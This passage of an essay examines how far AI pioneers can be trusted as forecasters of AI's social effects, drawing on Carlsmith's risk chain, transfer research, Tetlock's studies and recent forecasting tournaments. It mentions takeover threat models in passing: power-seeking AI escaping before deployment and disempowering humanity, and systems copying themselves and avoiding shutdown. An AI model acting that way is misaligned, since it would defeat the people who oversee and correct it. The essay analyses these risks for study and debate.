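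The 5% figure is still unreliable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts such numbers with a case in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes can be that precise because he knows a jewel is inside one of six busts and has worked out everything else about how the suspect will behave. Nobody has a comparable list of possible futures for AI. The calculation is useful for finding where a person's estimate comes from, even if the estimate is poor.

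### Objections to the chain

The probabilities of the steps can be multiplied even if, as critics complain, the steps are not independent. Each probability only has to be conditional on the earlier steps, as Carlsmith's are. But people find it hard to imagine properly a world in which the earlier steps have happened. Suppose governments are equally likely to prove competent or careless. Under competent governments, large-scale failure has a 30% chance, and if it happens there is a 10% chance that it grows into disempowerment. Under careless ones, the chances are 90% and 70%. Someone who averages each step separately gets 60% and 40%, which multiply to 24%. The correct answer is 33%, because a world that has already had a large-scale failure probably has careless governments.

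Long chains can also push the product down. People are reluctant to call anything 99% likely. If they give 80% to each of six steps that are really almost certain, they end up with 26%, and with ten steps they would reach 11%. Carlsmith tested his own estimate by regrouping the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he concedes that he had grown used to thinking in six. The superforecasters' answers suggest that the problem is real. Their typical figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall figure was 1%. (Part of the gap may be a quirk of the statistics, since multiplying the medians of a group's answers need not give the median of the group's totals.)

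The same trick can make survival look unlikely. Someone could argue that for humanity to survive, researchers must solve alignment, every leading company must adopt the solution, no government may cut corners and no thief may steal an unsafe system. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, humanity's chance of survival is only 41%. Carlsmith replies that reducing an argument to fewer steps also has a drawback, because it can hide how many things have to happen.

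Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, thinks intuition errs in the opposite direction. When someone multiplies conditional probabilities, a single low one makes the total low, and people tend to forget how likely it is that at least one will be low. If six steps are each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, there is a 98% chance that at least one is at 10%, in which case the total cannot exceed 6%. Otherwise, the total is 53%. The average over all cases is 1.6%, the same as multiplying six 50% estimates, so the point does not by itself lower anybody's expected risk. It does mean that most of the risk may come from a few very dangerous possibilities, and that finding out which steps are unlikely could be very valuable.

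A more basic limitation is that catastrophe may come by other routes. Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a system might escape before anyone deployed it, or scientists might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) also list hazardous social conditions, including unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans, and enfeeblement, in which people become too dependent on machines to manage without them.

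*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who prefer a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the disaster to every combination of events that could cause it. Adding branches can only raise the total probability of disaster. It probably also raises the share that lies outside computer science, because displacement and dependence are largely economic and social processes. Both could still happen even if a scientist showed that no AI system would ever seek power.

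### Whether extreme capability makes institutions irrelevant

Defenders of the pioneers can dispute this sorting. They may argue that if a system is capable enough, how well governments are organized hardly matters. Chimpanzees do not control their own future, and better chimpanzee institutions would not change that. Russell makes the same comparison with gorillas. On this view, large-scale failure and disempowerment follow almost automatically once somebody deploys a sufficiently powerful system with the wrong goals. Setting the probability of each of these two steps to 100% raises Carlsmith's total to about 20%, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about feasibility and alignment, which AI scientists study.

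The comparison depends heavily on whether disempowerment counts as a technical premise. If it does, large-scale failure is the only mainly social premise left, and raising its probability from 20% to 80% raises the total only from 1.6% to 6.3%. Raising the probabilities of all three technical premises by the same amount raises the total from 0.4% to 25%.

The argument assumes that AI will become far more capable than people. Carlsmith points out that there is a lot of room between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable". A system that outperforms the best individual scientist may still lose to a large organization with good technology, including AI systems it controls. If those systems are almost as capable as the attacker, the quality of the defenders' institutions matters again.

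It also assumes that the margin opens before anyone can respond. Some people expect this because AI could speed up AI research, and the improved systems could then speed it up further. Carlsmith replies that such feedback loops can fade, and he does not rely on them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* surveys other critics, who question the assumption of rapidly accelerating growth or expect shortages of computing power and physical limits to slow it. AI scientists have some of the best evidence on how fast systems are improving, but the people who build chip factories are better placed to say how long construction takes.

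The most doubtful assumption may be that intelligence easily turns into power. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, as Carlsmith observes, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. An AI system seeking power would need computers, money and either automated factories or human helpers, and it would have to get them without alerting anyone able to stop it. Developing some technologies also requires physical experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is. A very capable system might find ways around these obstacles, and people would struggle to guess what they are. But computer security specialists, engineers and military analysts have at least as much evidence about the obstacles as someone who designs neural networks.

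Even if no institution could control the system once it was running, people would still have to decide to build it. Hinton seems to accept this, since giving Congress a year to act would be pointless if he thought nothing Congress did could affect the outcome. He therefore cannot use the argument from extreme capability to show that knowledge of politics is unnecessary.

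## Whether expert skill carries over to forecasting social events

Forecasting AI's effects on society may take some knowledge of politics, which the four scientists did not get from computer science. But their scientific experience may still help them forecast. Each has spent decades weighing evidence, working with probabilities and giving up ideas that failed, and at least some of that is probably useful outside a laboratory. Psychologists call using a skill in a new setting "transfer", and have studied it for more than a century.

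### Near and far transfer

Charles Judd ran a classic experiment on transfer in 1908, and Ballantyne describes the version that Hendrickson and Schroeder carried out in 1941 at an elementary school in Cincinnati. Boys fired BB guns at a small target under water. Light bends at the surface, so a boy who aims at where the target appears to be will miss. The experimenters explained this refraction to one group and only told the other to try to hit the target. When they changed the target's depth, the boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit it again.

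These boys applied a principle to a new problem, but the new problem was very similar to the old one. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, set out nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. Three concern what a person transfers, and six concern the setting, including the subject matter, the place, the time elapsed and the purpose of the task. Transfer is near when the settings are similar and far when they are not.

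When Hinton judges a new kind of neural network, he applies his skill to a similar problem, as a garage mechanic does when repairing a new model of a familiar engine. This is called near transfer. Predicting what Congress will do about the network is closer to far transfer, which means applying a skill to a very different problem, such as trying to run an election campaign on chess principles. The evidence about Congress comes from votes and committees instead of experiments, and it may take years to learn whether a prediction was right. Members of Congress can also hear his prediction and change course because of it.

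Skills sometimes carry over to unfamiliar material. In 1991 Samuel Wineburg, an educational psychologist, gave historians and high school seniors fragmentary and conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution, and asked them to explain what had happened. The students judged each document by their own experience, while the historians considered who the witnesses were and what they intended when deciding how far to believe them. Specialists in American history did best, but historians trained in other fields also did better than the students.

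By analogy, Bengio could probably read a study of automation and wages more critically than most people, though less well than a labour economist. That is an advantage, but working out what happened from documents is a different task from predicting what will happen next.

Other experiments show how easily transfer fails. In a puzzle called the radiation problem, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a beam strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In 1980 Gick and Holyoak paired this puzzle with one about warfare, whose solution is to divide an army and attack from several sides. People who had solved one failed to solve the other, because they did not see that the two had the same structure. A scientist may likewise know the principle that a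 political question requires but not think to use it.

People also apply skills to problems they don't fit. Researchers included a trick question among ordinary arithmetic problems for middle school pupils, asking how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three-quarters gave a number. One pupil who answered 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in problems like these. A computer scientist who treats a legislature as a system pursuing a single goal may be making the same mistake, applying a familiar method out of habit.

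Researchers disagree about how common transfer is. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some find hardly any evidence of it, while others think it is everywhere if one knows where to look. Barnett and Ceci think the two sides are often comparing different things. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but concluded that nobody had tested the conditions that matter for many of the important questions. None of the experiments above tested scientists on political questions, and results from schoolboys shooting air guns are weak evidence about how well a Nobel laureate can forecast social events.

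### When experts can trust their intuition

Studies of working professionals are more informative. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began a joint project expecting to disagree about professionals' judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders who correctly sensed that a building was about to collapse. As a young man, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he understood each one, but then learned from the training school that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

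Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that both experiences were typical of their settings. In skilled intuition, a cue in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how.

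Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true.

Training a neural network meets both conditions fairly well. A researcher changes a setting, runs the program and often sees within hours or days whether the errors have fallen. If the improvement looks like luck, she can run the program again from a different starting point. She can repeat this process thousands of times over a career. The largest models are too slow and expensive to train repeatedly, so intuitions about them depend partly on smaller experiments, but she still gets far more practice than most professionals.

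Nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting arms races. There have been few of them, each took years or decades, and nobody can rerun one under different leaders to see what changes. The feedback is unclear as well as slow. If two countries avoid war, someone who predicted a war can say that it nearly happened or that it is still coming. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts close to "zero-validity", meaning that the available cues have almost no value for predicting the outcome. In their example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

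Their argument is about intuition, and a probability of extinction must rest at least partly on intuition unless it was calculated. Someone might reach a forecast by explicit reasoning instead, but Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, set much the same requirements for any expertise that comes from experience. A professor of international relations does not meet them either, because they have no more experience of AI arms races than Hinton does.

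Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills and poor at noticing fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. An unskilled judgment can feel just like a skilled one, so confidence from one task spreads to another. This seems a good explanation of how an eminent scientist could overreach without arrogance. Hinton's intuitions about neural networks turned out to be right when most of his colleagues thought them wrong, and he would not be able to feel that an intuition about Congress was not backed by the same skill.

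Ballantyne prefers to explain trespassers' confidence by their inability to see their own ignorance, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. The usual evidence for this effect is open to a statistical objection. Suppose everyone who takes a test guesses that they did better than 60% of the others, whatever their actual result. The bottom quarter beat about 12% on average, so they overestimate themselves by 48 points. The top quarter beat about 88%, so they underestimate themselves by 28. A chart of these guesses would seem to show that the weakest people have the least insight, although nobody in this example has any. Luck exaggerates the pattern, because some people land in the bottom quarter on a bad day and were right to expect better. The effect may still be real, but the explanation based on fractionated expertise doesn't depend on it.

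### Tetlock's twenty years of forecasts

The best-known evidence on how well experts predict political events is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. His volunteers were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others whose work involved some forecasting. He asked them whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, which party would win a presidential election, and whether there would be open war in Korea. Only some of the questions fell within their specialties. According to PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019), the forecasts covered 1984 to 2003.

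Sources differ on how many predictions the study collected. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports about 29,000 from 284 experts. PanAm Post gives roughly 28,000, while Marginal Revolution's *Don’t trust expert predictions* (2005) gives 82,361. The larger figure probably counts every probability separately. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, explains that the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,500.

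Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with random guesses and with a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the rule. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all three.

Specialists' expertise also did little to improve their forecasts. Tetlock sees no reason to think that contributors to top journals read emerging situations any better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers do, according to a passage from the book quoted in Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*. Gardner and Tetlock add that in political and economic forecasting the predictive value of doctorates, professorships and even Nobel Prizes is "disconcertingly close to zero". They presumably had economists in mind, but a Nobel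 Prize in physics is unlikely to have more predictive value.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and famous experts

The averages combine two kinds of thinker who performed very differently. Tetlock called them foxes and hedgehogs, after a line of Greek poetry in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite idea to many subjects, kept their analysis simple and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources, changed direction in the middle of an argument and were willing to say "maybe". As a group, the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better than guessing and sometimes beat simple extrapolation too. The two groups did not differ by political ideology, qualifications or access to secret information.

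Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained only 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Foxes forecast better inside their specialties than outside them. But hedgehogs were notably weak at long-term forecasts in their own fields, according to CXO Advisory, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea. An open-minded outsider might therefore forecast better than a specialist committed to a theory.

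The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes Menand's summary that accuracy fell as experts became more self-confident and better known. Tetlock (2005) says in the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, that the media prize pundits who have the tenacity to win ideological fights, and that good judgment went with the opposite trait.

The four scientists did not become famous as pundits, so this finding may not apply to them directly. Tetlock also says something more relevant to them, that good political judgment was inversely related to a quality prized in scientists, the tenacity to reduce complicated appearances to something simple underneath. Hinton kept working on neural networks while they were unpopular, when someone more accommodating might have given up. Russell has built much of his work around the single idea of a rational agent. These habits made their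 careers, but on Tetlock's evidence they may be a handicap in political forecasting. Still, someone who is stubborn about neural networks can be open-minded about politics, and Hinton sounds like one of Tetlock's foxes when he says that nobody really knows what will happen.

### Who the outsiders were

The design of Tetlock's questions is one of several limits on what his book can show. Writing for Econlib (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the questions made random guessing look too good, because Tetlock had already narrowed the possible answers to a few sensible categories, which normally takes knowledge. A random guess among three plausible candidates for Treasury Secretary will be right a third of the time, but a random guess among all adult Americans will almost never be right. An expert asked the same open question would still name a plausible candidate.

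Caplan also pointed out that the book contains only one major comparison between experts and ordinary people. The ordinary people were Berkeley psychology undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts and worse than chance. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers, which seems to go beyond what Tetlock tested. The outsiders who nearly matched the specialists were mainly other experts in the study, answering questions outside their own fields.

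So Tetlock did compare specialists with trespassers, but most of the trespassers were forecasting in fields close to their own. An expert on the Soviet Union who forecasts Canadian politics already knows how elections, budgets and party splits usually go. A computer scientist who has rarely thought about such things might do as well as that expert or as badly as the undergraduates. Tetlock's figures don't show which, though the research on transfer gives some reason to expect a result in between.

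The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues admit that the study had no public winners or losers, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. A later competition showed that people could forecast much better when someone kept score.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which five teams forecast hundreds of world events. One question, cited in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most questions looked between a month and a year ahead. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Its best method put the chance on the correct side of 50%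 in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It also did 60% better than the simple average of forecasts from a control group whose members worked alone and without training.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to estimate what helped. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters gave an advantage of about 10%. Training that warned people about common errors gave about another 10%, and so did working in teams or trading in prediction markets. The largest gain, 35%, came from the statistical method of combining forecasts. It takes the group's average and pushes it away from 50%, because each person usually holds only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. One simple version squares the odds, so an average of 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3, becomes 49 to 9, or about 84%.

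Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their results did not fall back towards the average the following year, as would be expected if they had reached the top by luck. Econlib (2015) reports that the best predictor of becoming a superforecaster was a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself, which was roughly three times as strong a predictor as intelligence. Intelligence and knowledge helped up to a point but added little beyond it, according to a passage from Tetlock's later book quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Having a Crystal Ball* (2015).

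These results suggest that outsiders can forecast well, but they offer little evidence that Hinton or LeCun can. The superforecasters earned their standing by making hundreds of forecasts on questions with deadlines and seeing their scores. This gave them the quick and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. A scientist who makes a few large predictions in interviews doesn't get comparable feedback.

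These figures don't show that generalists beat experts, though people sometimes cite the project as proof that they do. The 60% margin is over other volunteers, not over specialists in Russian politics or the oil market. A fair comparison with specialists would also require putting them through the same selection, since the top 2% of almost any group will beat the average member of another. The organizers chose questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded remote dangers. Forecasts for the next few months also don't test anyone's ability to predict events decades ahead.

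### Whether the resident expert would do better

Tetlock's book supports critics of the AI pioneers in one respect: it suggests that a computer scientist should not expect to forecast politics well, since people who study it for a living can barely do so. But it also makes the argument for replacing the pioneers with political scientists much weaker. People who object to trespassing usually want the audience to listen to a political scientist about Congress instead of Hinton, and on Tetlock's evidence the political scientist's forecast might not be much better.

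The objection to Hinton's confidence still holds, as does the advice to consult a specialist in legislatures. But the specialist's records of past bills may be more useful than any prediction the specialist makes about an AI bill, since simple extrapolation from the past was more accurate than the average expert.

This conclusion depends on the question, however. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked small groups for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 on which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters (lower is better). When specialists called something more likely than not, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared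 with 45% for the others. Specialists scored 0.097 on which borders would change and the others scored 0.092, too small a difference to be meaningful.

The groups were small, with only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. But the result is evidence against Kahneman and Klein's claim that long-term political forecasting must fail. One possible reason for the contrast is that building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and years of work, so someone who understands the process can tell which countries are close, while breaking up a country has no such fixed requirements. If that is right, computer scientists could have an advantage on questions such as which countries will be able to build a powerful AI system, but much less of one on whether those countries will go to war over it.

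The same forecasters also estimated the probability of nuclear war. Specialists put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues then calculated what the scores would have been if one had occurred.

| History | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
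| No nuclear war by 2022, as happened | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The specialists' forecasts would have been less accurate than the other group's in either of the histories with a war. Low forecasts of nuclear war, like low forecasts of extinction, look best until the event happens. The two groups gave almost the same chances of war over longer periods, about 30% over the next 50 years and 40% over the next 100, so trusting the specialists more would barely have changed anyone's view of the long run.

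Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recommend a different scoring rule for such events, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it occurs. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the first person does twice as badly.

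## How well AI experts have forecast AI and its effects

Tetlock collected most of his forecasts before AI was a serious political subject. In 2022, he and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with AI as one of its main topics. Specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions, and the outcomes of some are now known, so the tournament tests AI expertise more directly than his earlier work could.

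### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on various threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute, explains that participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organizers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. These were the median estimates for AI:

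| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people survive) | 3% | 0.38% |

Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is well above even the experts' figure for extinction, and LeCun's complete lack of worry would be unusual in either group.

Only about 30 AI experts gave these estimates, and they were probably not typical of AI scientists. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about extinction is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who dismiss the risk of extinction don't usually volunteer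 to spend months debating it, so few of them were likely to be among the experts who stayed.

In a follow-up survey, the organizers asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. So most of the disagreement was about what would happen once such AI existed, as it was when superforecasters answered Carlsmith's questions.

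Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The five AI experts who did it best gave a median estimate of 0.24% for the risk of extinction, less than a tenth of the median for all the experts. Skill at predicting others might be a sign of good judgment, but Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

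*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that hardly any participants changed their minds after being paid to argue for four months. It suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they do not expect to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

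### The scores three years later

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

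But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The experts in Tetlock's earlier research also struggled to beat simple extrapolation.

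The experts did have an advantage in forecasting AI itself. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on standard tests (benchmarks) and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
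| Score on MMLU (questions on academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The four outcomes in the table are closer to one test than to four independent ones, because they all depended on language models improving quickly, and anyone who was right about that was likely to be right about all four. We therefore can't simply multiply the ratios between the columns, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

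Another reason for caution is that part of the AI experts' advantage may come from a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot of their own technology. On the climate technology questions, experts expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology.

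The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. The Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it didn't. A scientist who predicted the Olympiad result correctly would not have earned special trust about extinction. The worried participants also can't be dismissed as bad forecasters, since they were about as accurate as the others.

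### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another, smaller project, this time only on AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

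At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of an AI existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they had done so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

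Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a system with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

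The groups agreed closely about the technology. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They were also fairly close on the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450.

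The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The groups disagreed, too, about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond to danger. Only part of this is computer science, so an expert on how neural networks learn still has to judge whether past extinctions are a good guide to humanity's future.

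Some of the sceptics did not find their own numbers reassuring. One said that for sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk".

### What AI researchers predicted in surveys

Surveys of AI researchers reach more people than forecasting tournaments do, but require much less work from each participant. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach human level, and the median answer was 2056. The answer depended on the wording. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years. When researchers were asked how likely it was within 40 years, the median answer was only 30%.

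Later versions of the survey had a similar problem. In 2023, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation, although an occupation seems to consist of tasks. How a question is asked can have an enormous effect on estimates for unlikely events. In a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. One of the Institute's employees thought this would affect specialists less, because most already had considered views, but a critic replied that even a much smaller effect would change their estimates a lot.

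The 2016 researchers also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, scored these forecasts in February 2023 in what it called a quick analysis. By its count, the researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be feasible by then, and 10 were. They seem to have judged the overall pace well. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

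The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost exactly the researchers' score. The scoring method was a little unfair to them, because Rethink Priorities generally rounded their forecasts down instead of working out a probability for the exact date. When Rethink Priorities shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers' ordering was better than a random one.

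Since then, AI has advanced much faster than the survey predicted. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students, by 2051. AI reached gold level at the mathematical Olympiad for school students in 2025. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities analysis noted that experts in the 2022 survey had predicted that several milestones were about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months and one that AI had clearly already reached. He concluded that the earlier group had probably been lucky.

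Surveys also weight every answer equally, however little the respondent has thought about the question. Field's survey suggests that this matters a good deal for estimates of catastrophe, because many of the experts in it barely knew the basic ideas of AI safety. The survey had a low response rate, so its proportions are rough.

### The current panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, is the best source on what experts now expect. Every month it collects forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports no systematic differences between the predictions of the panel's computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy professionals. If designing AI systems gave people a distinctive view of their effects, some difference should have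 appeared. These groups could still all be wrong, even though their predictions are similar.

The panel's first results drew criticism for the wording of one question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually say each description fitted best. The Forecasting Research Institute then reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. That was a mistake, because someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think victory almost certain. The Institute corrected the wording after the blogger titotal and others explained the error.

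Critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists who expected less had no slower option to choose. One of the researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, reports clearer numbers from later rounds. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, defined this time as an affordable system better than 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

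Panelists also forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. Most of the progress that the panel expected over eight months had come in less than three weeks.

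This is one result, and the Institute does not yet appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel. But the superforecasters no longer look slower than the experts. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's overall impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. The experts' advantage in 2022 may have come mostly from noticing AI's progress before it was obvious to everyone.

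Experts' estimates of the danger from AI depend heavily on how fast it progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period this century if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Experts gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, while superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

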